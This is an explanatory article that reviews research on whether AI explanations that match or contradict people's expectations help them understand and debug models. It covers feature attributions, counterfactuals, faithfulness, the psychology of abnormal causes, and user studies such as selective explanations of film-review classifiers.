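# Do expected or surprising explanations better help people learn from and debug AI models?

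## How an explanation can match or contradict what a person expects

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that develops methods for explaining why a model gave a particular output. The most accurate models often contain millions of learned numbers, and nobody can follow how those numbers turn a loan application into a refusal or an X-ray into a diagnosis. Explanation methods instead give a person (the recipient) a short account of the reasons, which the recipient interprets using what they already believe about loans or X-rays.

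An explanation is expected if it gives reasons the recipient already thought relevant, and surprising if it gives reasons they would not have predicted. People accept expected explanations more easily. A surprising explanation may expose a fault in the model, teach the recipient something true, or be wrong. Researchers disagree about which kind an explanation method should aim for, partly because they conflate several meanings of "surprising".

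### One house, two explanations

In *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis on how to judge explanation methods, Honegger (2018) imagines a model that predicts a very high price for one house. The house has three balconies, more than any other house in the data. It is also larger than average, in an excellent location and recently renovated, and each of these features adds as much to the predicted price as the balconies do. Suppose that the average house costs 500,000, that the model prices this one at 600,000, and that each of the four features accounts for 25,000 of the difference.

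A list of that sort is a feature attribution: it scores how much each feature, or property of the input, contributed to the prediction. One common way to calculate the scores uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and treat the features as players sharing a payout. To score the balconies, the method takes some combination of values for the other features, asks the model for a price with three balconies, asks again with a number of balconies drawn at random from the data, and records the difference. The average of such differences over all combinations is the balconies' contribution. The contributions then add up to the gap between this prediction and the average one:

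600,000 = 500,000 + 25,000 (size) + 25,000 (location) + 25,000 (renovation) + 25,000 (balconies)

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output, for example "with one balcony, the predicted price would have been below 580,000". This suits the way people ask questions, since someone who asks why the price is high usually means high compared with the price they expected. It is less certain that counterfactuals teach people how the model works. In the experiment reported in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactuals that named a single changed value had no statistically significant effect on people's understanding of the model, while those that gave a range of values clearly improved it.

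Few recipients want all four items in the attribution, so suppose the seller gets only a short version. "The house is large, well located and newly renovated" is an expected explanation. "The house has three balconies" is, for most people, a surprising one. Both are true of the model but incomplete, and they differ only in what the explainer selected. *Human-friendly Explanations*, the textbook chapter that the balcony example comes from, recommends including an unusual feature, such as the balconies, if it influenced the prediction, even when ordinary features had the same influence. Honegger goes further and concludes that explanation methods should attribute higher importance to unusual features that have a significant impact. A method can mention the balconies first and still describe the model correctly, but it misdescribes the model if it scores them at 50,000 because they are unusual.

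### What the surprise is about

The seller in this example could be surprised by the output, if they expected 500,000 and the model predicted 600,000. They could be surprised by the feature's value, since three balconies are rare. Or they could be surprised that the model uses the feature, because it had never occurred to them that balconies affect a price.

A feature can have an unusual value but an expected effect on the model's prediction. An estate agent who knows that buyers pay for balconies will find three of them unusual but won't be surprised that they affect the price. *Human-friendly Explanations* gives an example of the reverse, in which a model lowers the price of a few houses as their size increases. The houses are of ordinary size, but the effect contradicts the common belief that larger houses cost more. Writers on the subject call the feature "abnormal" in both situations.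 The advice to mention abnormal features rests on psychological findings about rare causes, so it may not apply to features whose use by the model is unexpected. Anyone can measure rarity from the data, but whether the model's use of a feature is unexpected depends on the person judging it.

Surprise at a model's output affects whether people read the explanation at all. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) argues that non-experts who generally trust a system ask it for reasons mainly when it has done something they did not expect. Participants in another study, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), failed attention checks. The paper suggests this happened because people probably do not read explanations closely when the task is easy and the AI's suggestion confirms their first view, but it did not test this directly. If this hypothesis is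 right, explanations may not expose a bad model that gives the expected price for an absurd reason, because people will skip the explanation.

### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers often conflate: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. For example, "large, well located and newly renovated" is a plausible explanation of a model's price estimate for almost any expensive house, but it is faithful only if the model relied on those features.

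They argue that nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because a person who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also argue that checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the highlights that look more sensible, and their decisions improve, although by design the highlights have no connection to what the model did.

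A better test is to change the input. If an attribution ranks the balconies highest, one can remove them and check whether the predicted price changes. The test works less well on large language models, which can write out explanations of their own answers. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that such a model may predict the same sentiment after every word that carries sentiment is deleted, yet change its answer when a comma is deleted. They add that plausibility varies with expertise. A medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson, while a doctor readily sees that the reasoning is flawed. The same explanation can therefore be what one person expects and surprise another.

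### Four causes of a surprising explanation

An estate agent might read "three balconies" and be surprised that the model uses balconies at all. This could happen in four ways.

The model may be faulty. Perhaps the few houses with several balconies in its training data were all in one fashionable development, so it learned to predict higher prices for houses with balconies anywhere.

The explanation may be unfaithful. The model may ignore balconies, and the attribution method may have given them credit that belongs to floor area, because large houses tend to have more balconies. To the person reading the explanation, this looks the same as a faulty model. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, stress that people cannot confidently tell whether the model or the explanation has failed. They give examples of image heatmaps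 where the model, the explanation method, both or neither may be at fault. A viewer who judges by how plausible the heatmap looks reaches the right conclusion in only one of these scenarios. In the others, the viewer may lose trust in a sound model or, which they consider worse, gain trust in a flawed one.

The recipient's belief may be wrong. Buyers may in fact pay extra for balconies, and the agent may have missed it.

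Finally, the explanation may omit context that would make sense of it. In an example from Spillner and colleagues, a household robot that has helped to bake a birthday cake puts it outside on the patio table. Asked why, the robot could answer that the cake must stay cool, but the owner already knows this and only wonders why the cake is not in the fridge. The robot may have left out that the cake is too big for the fridge, or that the patio is much cooler today than it was earlier in the week. Many feature attributions similarly leave out how features interact, so "three balconies: +25,000" may be puzzling until someone adds that all three face the sea. People also fill in missing context themselves. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), summarising earlier studies, reports that people generalise from an explanation of one case to beliefs about the whole model, and infer more from attributions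 than the attributions support. An agent who takes "+25,000" to mean that any house gains that sum from three balconies is surprised by their own inference, since the attribution applies only to the house being explained.

Each of the four causes calls for a different response: repairing the model, distrusting the explanation method, changing one's mind, or asking for more detail. A person who always responds by repairing the model will judge sound models faulty because their explanations look wrong.

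### Should explanations fit what people believe?

One position is that explanations should match what people expect. *Human-friendly Explanations* lists consistency with prior beliefs as a feature of a good explanation, because people tend to devalue or ignore whatever contradicts their beliefs. Even an accurate explanation doesn't help someone who dismisses it. The chapter also acknowledges that enforcing this consistency can make a model less accurate. A developer could prevent the model from ever predicting a lower price as size increases, but the model learned that pattern because it improved the predictions.

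Honegger reports the same criterion and then declines to use it. People's prior knowledge often holds only in a narrow domain, so the criterion conflicts with truthfulness, and building it into an explanation method would be counterproductive. The axiomatic framework in the thesis has three requirements, and none of them mentions the recipient's beliefs:

- Identity: identical inputs must get identical explanations.
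- Separability: inputs that differ must get explanations that differ.
- Stability: similar inputs must get similar explanations. For numerical predictions such as prices, this means that when one ranks the other houses by their distance from a given house, and ranks their explanations by distance from that house's explanation, the two rankings must correlate positively.

These requirements catch real defects, such as a method that attributes the same prediction for the same house to the balconies on one run and the garage on the next. But they cannot show whether a surprising explanation is true. A method that copied out each house's measurements and labelled them importances would satisfy all three without using the model. Honegger accepts that the axioms are necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be interpretable.

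Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, come closer to the first position. They divide failures of explanation into system-specific and user-specific ones. System-specific failures are technical ones in which the prediction is wrong, the explanation is unfaithful, or explanations contradict one another. In user-specific failures, the system works but the explanation still fails the user because it has the wrong format, cognitive biases distort how the user reads it, or its content contradicts what an expert user knows. They call the last kind counterintuitive explanations and list ways to mitigate them, such as adding users' knowledge to the explanation method or changing the model so that its explanations agree with that knowledge. Their concern is that counterintuitive explanations can make people doubt accurate predictions, as happened in work they cite on insurance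 fraud.

They also grant that a counterintuitive explanation is not necessarily a failure, since developers can use one to fix problems in a system and scientists can use one to discover something. This fits poorly with the rest of the typology, because their user-specific category assumes an accurate model and a faithful explanation, which rules out the first two causes of surprise. In practice, nobody can be sure of either. A developer who makes every explanation agree with expert knowledge removes the surprises that reveal real problems along with those that don't.

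The same problem affects how researchers score explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues gathered evaluation metrics from 362 publications and sorted them under seven desirable qualities, including plausibility. A method that faithfully reports a model's reliance on something absurd will score poorly on plausibility because the report is accurate.

The opposite position is that an explanation is useful because it differs from what the person expects. Spillner and colleagues propose that a system should keep a record of what its user probably knows, and explain its behaviour using whichever of its own facts or rules is most likely to surprise them. When the system and user disagree, one of them lacks knowledge or holds a belief the other does not share, and the explanation should show where. The user can then correct the system if it is wrong, or learn something if it is not. This is a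 design proposal for robots that reason with explicit rules. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) objects to plausibility on principle, because the person asking wants to understand how the model decided, not to be persuaded to agree with it.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people judged factual claims with help from an AI system that supplied both explanations and evidence. Some commented that conflicts between the two helped them follow the system's reasoning, and one wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." These are participants' impressions, and the type of explanation made no measurable difference to their confidence or trust.

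### Three goals, and why intuition matters

Much of this dispute is about what the recipient is trying to do. Even *Human-friendly Explanations* tells readers who are debugging a model to ignore its advice and ask for every factor behind the prediction.

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 studies of explanations with human participants and found that the measures of understanding all concerned one of three things. Here f is the true relation between inputs and answers, and g is the model. To predict the model, a person needs to know g(X) for an input X. To find its faults, they need to know when g(X) differs from f(X). To learn about the world, they need to know f. The paper deals with classification, so in the house example the question becomes whether the house will sell for more than 550,000. The three goals are then to predict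 the model's answer, to notice when it is wrong, and to find out what makes houses sell for that much.

They prove that explanations serve these goals unequally. If people have not seen the model's answer, an explanation can help them guess it, because the explanation comes from the model, g. Once they have seen the answer, an explanation derived from g alone cannot improve their knowledge of the truth, f, or of the model's errors, unless they bring some intuition about the task. This is because the explanation method never had access to f, and the model's answer is assumed to be the best that g can offer. Given the input and the model, the explanation therefore adds no information about f. They illustrate this with an alien who understands no human language and watches a model sort news by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this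 string with sports, but not whether the model is right to do so.

Chen and colleagues identify two kinds of intuition that matter here. Intuitions about relevance concern whether the model should use a feature at all, and intuitions about mechanism concern whether the feature should push the answer in a particular direction. A real estate agent who thinks that balconies are irrelevant to price, or that they should lower it, has reason to suspect an error when the explanation shows otherwise. Someone without such intuitions could not be surprised by the explanation, and so would have no such reason. How reliable the agent's suspicion is depends on how good the intuition is.

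Their experiment shows how these intuitions affect agreement with a model. The 242 participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, given each person's age and education, a model's prediction, and which feature had mattered more to that prediction. The researchers relabelled the features "A" and "B" for 106 participants, which removed most of what they could know about the task. With little basis for objecting, this group agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real labels.

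In the group that saw real labels, 70 people held the intuitions the researchers had assumed: that income rises with age and education, and that education matters more. When both the prediction and the highlighted feature fitted those beliefs, they agreed with the model 90.7% of the time. Agreement fell to 83.6% when the prediction stayed the same but the explanation credited a feature they didn't expect. It fell much further, to 25% or lower, when the prediction itself went against their beliefs. The result confirms that people accept expected reasons more readily. But because the model was synthetic and the study measured agreement, it cannot show whether people who rejected the surprising reason were right to do so.

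An explanation can also change the intuitions that people bring to the next case, and this is how a recipient could learn about the world. Chen and colleagues describe a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as an important sign of one. The word does help to predict which reviews are fake, although most people see it as irrelevant and Chen and colleagues use it to show how an intuition can flag a likely error. It helps for two reasons. People who invent a review tend to leave out specific details such as the street or the neighbourhood, and the fake reviews in this dataset came from paid writers whom researchers had asked to write about hotels in Chicago. A recipient who works out the first reason has learned something about how people lie. The second is a fact about one dataset, and anyone who applied it to reviews of hotels in Boston would form a false belief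 from a faithful explanation.

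## What people ask for when an event or an AI output is unexpected

The advice to mention abnormal features comes from research on how people explain things to one another. The idea that people want reasons mainly when an output surprises them also comes from this research. Psychologists studied both long before anyone wanted explanations for a neural network's outputs.

### How people pick one cause out of many

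Suppose a train derails, and it would have stayed on the track if it had been slower or lighter, or if one of the rails had not been bent. The speed, the weight and the bent rail were all necessary, yet almost anyone asked for the cause will name the bent rail. In 1986 the psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed the abnormal conditions focus model to explain such choices. According to the model, people compare the event with a normal case in which it did not happen. Trains of this weight run at this speed every day without derailing, so people treat speed and weight as background. The bent rail differs from the normal case, so people call it the cause.

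How people explain an accident depends on the normal case they compare it with, even when the facts of the accident are the same. An engineer who knows that a dozen trains crossed the same bent rail safely that morning, all at half the speed, will blame the speed.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) brought this research to people who build AI systems. Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation, and complained that most work on explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why P happened instead of some Q, which he calls the foil. Another is that explanations are selective. People hardly ever expect the complete cause of an event, and are good at choosing one or two causes from a very long list.

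An event that violates an expectation prompts the question, and the event the person expected becomes the foil. Abnormality also guides which cause the explainer cites. But unexpected events and abnormal causes don't always occur together. A seller who gets the price they expected has no reason to ask why, however odd the three balconies are. A seller surprised by the price will ask, and the most useful answer may be quite ordinary, for example that the location is worth more than they thought. A rule that tells an AI system to cite abnormal features covers only the choice of cause.

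### What listeners infer from the chosen cause

People are consistent in how they choose which causes to mention, so listeners can learn more from an explanation than it states. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg give the example of Suzy, who must pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She knows one subject well and the other badly, but her flatmate has forgotten which is which. When Suzy says she got in because she passed anatomy, the flatmate can guess that anatomy was her weak subject.

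The inference works because both tests were necessary. Researchers assumed for decades that people always prefer abnormal causes, but more recent experiments found that people tend to cite the normal cause when either one would have been enough alone.

Kirfel and colleagues tested which of two causes people choose to explain an outcome, with 154 participants in their first experiment. Some watched clips of two billiard balls that each had to get past a blocker to hit a third ball and send it through a gate. One blocker let a ball through 80% of the time and the other 20%. In one version both balls had to get past, and in the other one was enough. Other participants watched an office story about a motion detector, where the abnormal event was an employee coming in against the boss's instructions. In the key clips, both causes occurred and participants chose which one explained the outcome.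 They chose the abnormal cause 89% of the time when both causes were necessary, but only 32% of the time when either was sufficient.

The participants then learned which cause a fictional observer named Ben had cited, and judged whether it was the normal or the abnormal one. They answered on a 100-point slider, where higher numbers favoured "abnormal" and the midpoint meant "unsure". When both causes had been necessary, the average answer was 85. When either was sufficient, it was 41, which leans slightly towards "normal". It made no difference whether the abnormal event was rare or forbidden.

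A listener can also reason the other way, from a cause they know to be abnormal to how the causes combine. Kirfel and colleagues describe this with Bayes' rule, and the selection rates above show how it works. If the listener starts out thinking that the two structures are equally likely, and then hears the abnormal cause, the probability that both causes were necessary is

0.89 × 0.5 / (0.89 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.5) ≈ 0.74

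Their second experiment confirmed that people draw this kind of conclusion. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) derives both inferences from a formal model of conversation, in which the listener considers which cause a speaker would have preferred to mention in each possible situation.

This could lead people to misunderstand AI explanations. A feature attribution usually lists the highest-scoring feature first, whether or not it is unusual. Someone who sees "three balconies" at the top of the list and interprets it as the flatmate interpreted Suzy's explanation may conclude that the balconies were unusual and that the price would have been far lower without them. In a model that simply adds up contributions, removing the balconies lowers the price by 25,000 and leaves the other contributions unchanged. Kirfel and colleagues studied explanations given by a person, so whether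 people draw the same inferences from software is an open question.

### What people want to know about a text classifier

If people ask "why P instead of Q?", an explanation of an unexpected output should address Q. Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, tested this by showing 181 participants an automated classifier's labels for various texts, each with a factual or counterfactual explanation. If the classifier labels a news story as politics, for example, a factual explanation gives the reasons for that label, such as the words "minister" and "vote". A counterfactual explanation gives the changes that would have led the classifier to label the story as sport, which the reader expected.

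Riveiro and Thill predicted that factual explanations would suit expected outputs and counterfactual explanations would suit unexpected ones. They were right about expected outputs. For unexpected outputs, neither type seemed appropriate, although there were signs that counterfactual explanations contained at least some of what people needed. They found this somewhat surprising because contrastive explanation is well established in the social sciences.

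In *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, Riveiro (2024) frames the hypotheses in terms of correct and incorrect predictions, assuming that people expect the correct label. An unexpected output was therefore also a mistake. If the classifier labels a football story as politics, people may not want to hear what would have made it a story about sport, since they think it already is one. The experiment doesn't show what people would want if the classifier's output were unexpected but correct.

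In a follow-up, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (2022), Riveiro and Thill asked people what explanations they wanted instead of supplying them. Participants read scenarios about a text classifier. One group could choose a factual explanation, a counterfactual one, a hybrid of the two, other information, or no explanation. Another group (55 people) answered in their own words.

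When the output matched expectations, most participants wanted no explanation, and those who wanted one preferred the factual type. When the output was unexpected, preferences changed and participants agreed less, especially those who chose from the list. The free-text answers slightly favoured mechanistic explanations, which describe how the system's internal workings led to the output. The list did not include that type as a named option, which may partly explain why the two groups differed. Riveiro and Thill conclude that results in this area are sensitive to the exact set-up.

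The psychology of explanation thus predicts fairly well when people will want an explanation of an AI output, but it predicts rather poorly what they will want the explanation to contain. One guess is that an unexpected output from a machine raises a doubt that an unexpected event among people usually doesn't. The flatmate assumes that Suzy knows how she got into medical school. But a person looking at a wrong label may first want to know whether the classifier works at all, which neither a list of words nor a comparison with another label can show.

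### Disagreeing with an AI about one's own house

Interviews give more of the reasoning behind such preferences. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI. The interviewers used storyboards about four tasks: pricing a house, checking one's risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and learning to recognise birds for an exam. The AI's prediction agreed with the person's own estimate in some storyboards but not in others.

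People were less interested in the reasons when the prediction was what they expected. One said they would "not even waste my time" on them. The few who still wanted an explanation had a practical use for it. For example, a seller could repeat the reasons to a buyer who complained about the price, and someone at high risk of diabetes could look for a habit to change.

Most participants questioned the AI when its prediction was unexpected, but they did not always turn to its explanation. Some who felt sure of their own judgement would lose trust and look no further, and others would seek a second opinion, such as from a human expert. Most did want an explanation, and many of them wanted a list of the key features so they could see where the AI's reasoning differed from their own. One participant in the house task accepted that the AI might be right, because "it's checking things that I've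 never thought about". Participants also wanted to check whether the AI had all the information they had, and to add anything that was missing.

So these participants wanted to use the explanation both to catch the AI's mistakes and to correct their own. But those most confident in their own view might not open it, in which case a surprising explanation couldn't change their minds. The sample is small, and the participants were only describing what they would do.

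### Projecting one's own reasons onto the AI

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that people start by assuming an AI will decide as they would themselves. People then compare the AI's explanation with the one they would have given, and revise the assumption if the two do not match.

They tested the theory on an image classifier. Participants saw 89 photographs, each with two possible labels, one of them correct, and guessed which label the AI had chosen. A control group of 41 people had only the photograph. Another 46 also saw a saliency map, a heatmap that marks the regions with the most influence on the AI's decision. Separate groups outlined the regions that they thought mattered for each label. The theory combines these measurements using Bayes' rule:

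P(label | map, photograph) ∝ P(label | photograph) × p(map | label, photograph)

The first term on the right is what people expect without an explanation, which Yang and colleagues took from the control group's guesses. The second is how likely people would be to give this map themselves as the reason for that label. It falls off exponentially as the AI's map becomes less similar to the regions people outlined:

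p(map | label, photograph) = λ exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

Similarity is 1 when the two patterns match perfectly. The likelihood falls as similarity drops, at a rate set by λ, the only number the researchers fitted to the data. In one photograph, the choice was between "toaster" and "quill". Suppose 70% of people expect the AI to answer "toaster", but the map is four times as likely for "quill" as for "toaster". The weights are then 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for "toaster" and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for "quill", so the probability of "quill" rises from 30% to about 63%.

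Without a map, participants guessed in 73% of trials that the AI had chosen the correct label. The researchers had deliberately included many failures, and the AI had misclassified 59 of the 89 photographs. Maps made the guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong, and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. The theory's predictions correlated strongly with the participants' answers across photographs (rank correlation 0.86).

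Yang and colleagues summarise this by saying that people find explanations "more helpful when the AI is wrong". "Helpful" here means that people predicted the AI's answer more accurately, not that they rated the explanations as helpful. One of the two labels was always correct, so predicting the other one meant predicting a mistake. The result is good evidence that a surprising explanation can alert people to an error they would not have expected. The maps did not just make everybody more suspicious, because then accuracy should have fallen on correct answers about as much as it rose on wrong ones.

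The same mechanism can also mislead people. An AI sometimes attends to strange regions and still gets the answer right, in which case the theory predicts that people will wrongly infer a mistake. Some maps were also poor. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people who saw the map predicted the AI less accurately than people who did not.

### Wanting an explanation and being helped by it

Riveiro and Thill's second study and the *EUCA* interviews record what people want, which is weak evidence of what would help them. In the interviews, participants assembled their ideal explanation from printed cards, and in 83% of responses they judged that it would meet their needs. One participant, imagining a disagreement with the AI about diabetes, expected the cards to leave them "extremely convinced". But the cards were mock-ups that Jin and colleagues had filled with placeholder content, which did not have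 to come from any model, so the interviews could not show whether the participant would be right to be convinced.

Measuring performance instead of preference only partly solves the problem, because prior beliefs affect performance too. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes it rather than by its logic. For example, people reject a valid argument more often when it concludes that no birds can fly than when it concludes that no cats can fly. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) point out in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that this bias can also distort tests of AI explanations. If a model is usually right, people can predict its answers by giving their own, and the explanation wrongly gets the credit.

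One study compared two ways of highlighting the ten words that mattered most to a model's answer about a passage of text. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each word, while integrated gradients add up that sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The 123 participants tried to predict the answers of either a good model or a deliberately bad one, which always chose the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Without highlights, people predicted the bad model's answer only 16% of the time, and 48% of the time they gave the true answer instead. They did not work out the rule even though they saw the model's answer after every question.

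Both kinds of highlighting helped a great deal, but which one helped more depended on the model:

| What participants did | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the good model's answers | 79% | 84% |
| Predicted the bad model's answers | 69% | 58% |
| Picked the good model over the bad one | 89% | 95% |
| Picked the good model over a mediocre one | 85% | 52% |

A researcher who tested only the good model, as most earlier studies had done, would have recommended integrated gradients. The last two rows come from another experiment, in which 48 people looked at highlights from two models and chose the one they thought would perform better. People easily told the good model from the bad one with either method. But when they compared the good model with a mediocre one, whose answers also looked fairly sensible, people using integrated gradients did hardly better than chance.

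In that comparison, half of the comments on integrated gradients were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients might still be the more faithful method. If so, the highlights accurately showed which words the models had used, but participants couldn't use them because they would have chosen different words. An engineer who knew how such models work might have found the same highlights more useful.

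## Explanations limited to features the user considers relevant

When González and colleagues compared two kinds of highlighting, many participants complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. One remedy is to learn which words people consider relevant and play down the rest. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a system that does this and tested whether it helps people judge a model's answers. Their framework could instead put surprising features first, but they did not test this.

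### Three goals for selecting features

Lai and colleagues take three of the criteria by which people choose which causes to mention, turn them into goals for an AI explanation, and suggest uses for each:

| Goal | Features the explanation puts first | Suggested uses |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Those the recipient considers relevant to the task | Helping consumers judge reviews, helping loan officers assess risk, auditing a model for bias |
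| Abnormality | Those the recipient would find abnormal or surprising | Debugging a classifier, helping sales analysts discover patterns |
| Changeability | Those the recipient can change | Helping rejected loan applicants get a different decision |

Bias auditing belongs in the first row because race is relevant to the audit, even though nobody thinks it is relevant to whether someone will reoffend. An auditor who asks to see race and postcode will catch a model that relies on them. An explanation limited to the features the recipient asks about can therefore expose a fault, provided the recipient already suspects it.

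The abnormality goal covers both debugging and discovery, which have different requirements. For debugging, Lai and colleagues would ask engineers which features the model should not base its decisions on. Engineers can only list bad features they have thought of, and Lai and colleagues expect people to find the question hard to answer from scratch, so they suggest showing people the model's explanations and asking which parts look abnormal. For discovery, they would ask analysts which features are least familiar to them as predictors of sales. A feature selected for discovery must be correct as well as surprising, which they note may require more sophisticated algorithms.

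### Learning what a reader considers relevant

Lai and colleagues trained a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, using only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. It reached 85.2% accuracy. To explain each label, they used LIME, a feature attribution method that fits a simple model to approximate the complex one around a single input. They highlighted the ten highest-scoring words, using blue for words that pushed towards "positive" and red for those that pushed towards "negative", with darker shades for stronger effects.

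The selection then works in three steps:

1. A person gives input on ten reviews, which an algorithm picks because their important words recur in many other reviews. In the open-ended version, the person writes down the words that matter for judging the sentiment. In the critique version, the person sees the model's highlighted words and agrees or disagrees that each one is important.
2. The system trains a small "belief prediction model" on these answers. This is a logistic regression that estimates the probability that the person would call a given word relevant. It represents each word by 100 numbers that are similar for words of similar meaning, so someone who picks "excellent" will probably get "superb" as well.
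3. For each new review, the system takes the original explanation and greys out the highlighted words that the person would probably call irrelevant.

The belief prediction model also needs examples of irrelevant words. For these, Lai and colleagues used randomly chosen words that the person had not selected, rather than words people had disagreed with. The latter were unreliable because people tended to reject any word that pointed against the overall sentiment of the review.

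Greying out the words is a compromise, because removing them altogether would make the explanation easier to read but lose information about how the model works. Where that information is critical, as in debugging, Lai and colleagues suggest keeping the original highlights unchanged and adding extra highlighting to the selected words.

### One film review, two filters

One review in the study describes a science-fiction film with cheesy effects and poor acting that is fun to make jokes about. The ten highlighted words were "not", "bad", "good", "movie", "fun", "overall", "cheesy", "was", "annoying" and "watch". A typical reader might sort them like this:

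| Words | Relevance filter | Abnormality filter |
|---|---|---|
| bad, good, fun, cheesy, annoying | Keeps | Greys out |
| movie, overall, was, watch | Greys out | Keeps |
| not | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader |

Someone deciding whether the reviewer liked the film needs the first row. An engineer may learn more from the second row, because "was" has no obvious connection to a review's sentiment. With so few training reviews, the word may have been more common in the negative ones by chance. The engineer could delete "was" from a few dozen reviews and see whether the predictions change.

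The belief prediction model evaluates each word without its neighbours. This makes "not" difficult, because it means little by itself but matters a great deal before "good". "Not" was among the words the model greyed out most often, as was "bad" in the critique version. The filter is therefore only a rough guide to what people consider relevant.

### What the two experiments found

In the first experiment, 118 participants judged the sentiment of 20 reviews with the model's help. One of three groups saw the original explanations. The other two first gave input, either open-ended or critique-based, and then saw explanations selected to match it. The model was wrong on half of the reviews, far more often than in normal use, to provide enough mistakes to study.

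Selection did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.09) or over-reliance (p = 0.06), and the open-ended group tended to do worst on both. Participants in that group had supplied an average of only 11 relevant words each, mostly positive ones, compared with 52 in the critique group. As a result, their filters sometimes left irrelevant words highlighted. In a positive review of a young singer, one open-ended participant's filter left "this" and "to" highlighted as evidence that the review was negative, while a filter from the critique group greyed them out.

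Everyone in this experiment saw the same 20 reviews, and the mistakes were concentrated in two of them. Lai and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 161 new participants, none of whom gave any input. A single filter, trained on the majority opinion of the earlier critique group, selected the words for everyone who saw selective explanations. Two of the four groups judged randomly drawn reviews, again with the model wrong on half of them:

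| Random reviews | Original explanations | Selective explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the model | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Over-reliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Because the model was right exactly half the time, the table implies that people accepted its correct answers 93.6% of the time with the original explanations (2 × 69.0 − 44.4) and 95.1% of the time with the selective ones (2 × 63.3 − 31.5). So selection did not make people more suspicious in general, and nearly all of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers.

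The gain would be smaller in ordinary use. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, but the model was right 85.2% of the time, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to about 91%. The result is also fragile, because the same filter neither raised accuracy nor reduced over-reliance in the other two groups, which judged the original 20 reviews. Lai and colleagues plausibly attribute this to peculiarities of those reviews, but the main finding is then based on about 80 people.

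### Selecting words and giving input

Comparing the two experiments helps separate the effects of selecting explanations from the effects of asking people for input. In both experiments, participants felt they understood the model better with selective explanations, whether or not they had given input, so selection itself probably caused this. In the first experiment, those who gave input also rated the AI as more useful and the work as more mentally demanding. Neither effect appeared in the second, where nobody gave input. Lai and colleagues conclude that people valued the AI more because they had some control over it, and that the extra work came from giving input.

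This compares experiments with different participants and different filters. A cleaner test would include people who give input but still see the original explanations. If they also rated the AI as more useful, the selection could not be the reason.

People's feeling that they understand a model is also weak evidence that they do. In the second experiment, perceived understanding rose on the original 20 reviews, but accuracy did not.

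### How expected words can expose an error

People caught more mistakes when the explanation emphasised reasons they agreed with, possibly because this weakened the apparent support for wrong answers. Suppose the model wrongly labels a positive review as negative, and the explanation shows seven words in red for negative and three in blue for positive. If four of the red words are "this", "to", "was" and "movie", a relevance filter greys them out and leaves three red words and three blue. The reader no longer sees a clear majority for the wrong answer and may reread the review.

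Something similar happened in the second experiment. For the model's wrong predictions on random reviews, selection raised the share of highlighted words that supported the true answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. The share barely changed for its correct predictions (77.7% to 79.2%). The model therefore tended to rely on words that people consider irrelevant when it was wrong, and removing those words weakened the explanation's support for the wrong answer.

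This fits the proof by Chen and colleagues that people cannot learn more about the truth from an explanation derived only from the model than from the model's answer. A selective explanation also draws on human knowledge, because its filter reflects which words people know to express sentiment. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such outside information deliberately, for example by telling people how often the model is right when it relies on a particular word.

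However, the experiment does not show that people should see only expected reasons. The greyed-out words were still legible, so participants could notice that the model had relied on "this" and "to". Lai and colleagues suggest that the grey words may have contrasted the model's reasoning with the reader's. People may have rejected wrong answers because little sensible evidence remained, or because so much of the explanation had turned grey. Removing the irrelevant words completely would have helped to separate these two possibilities.

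Removing features the user considers irrelevant would be risky when the model's fault lies in one of them. For example, most positive reviews in the training data might come from one website and end with its name, and the model might learn to rely on that name. The explanation for a positive review would then highlight "excellent", "superb" and "joy", but the filter would hide the website's name. Because the prediction would be right and the highlighted words sensible, the user would have no warning that the model might fail on reviews from elsewhere.

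The filter also depends on people knowing the task. Most people have sound intuitions about film reviews but far fewer about fake hotel reviews, so a filter trained on their opinions would grey out "Chicago", the useful clue in Chen and colleagues' example.

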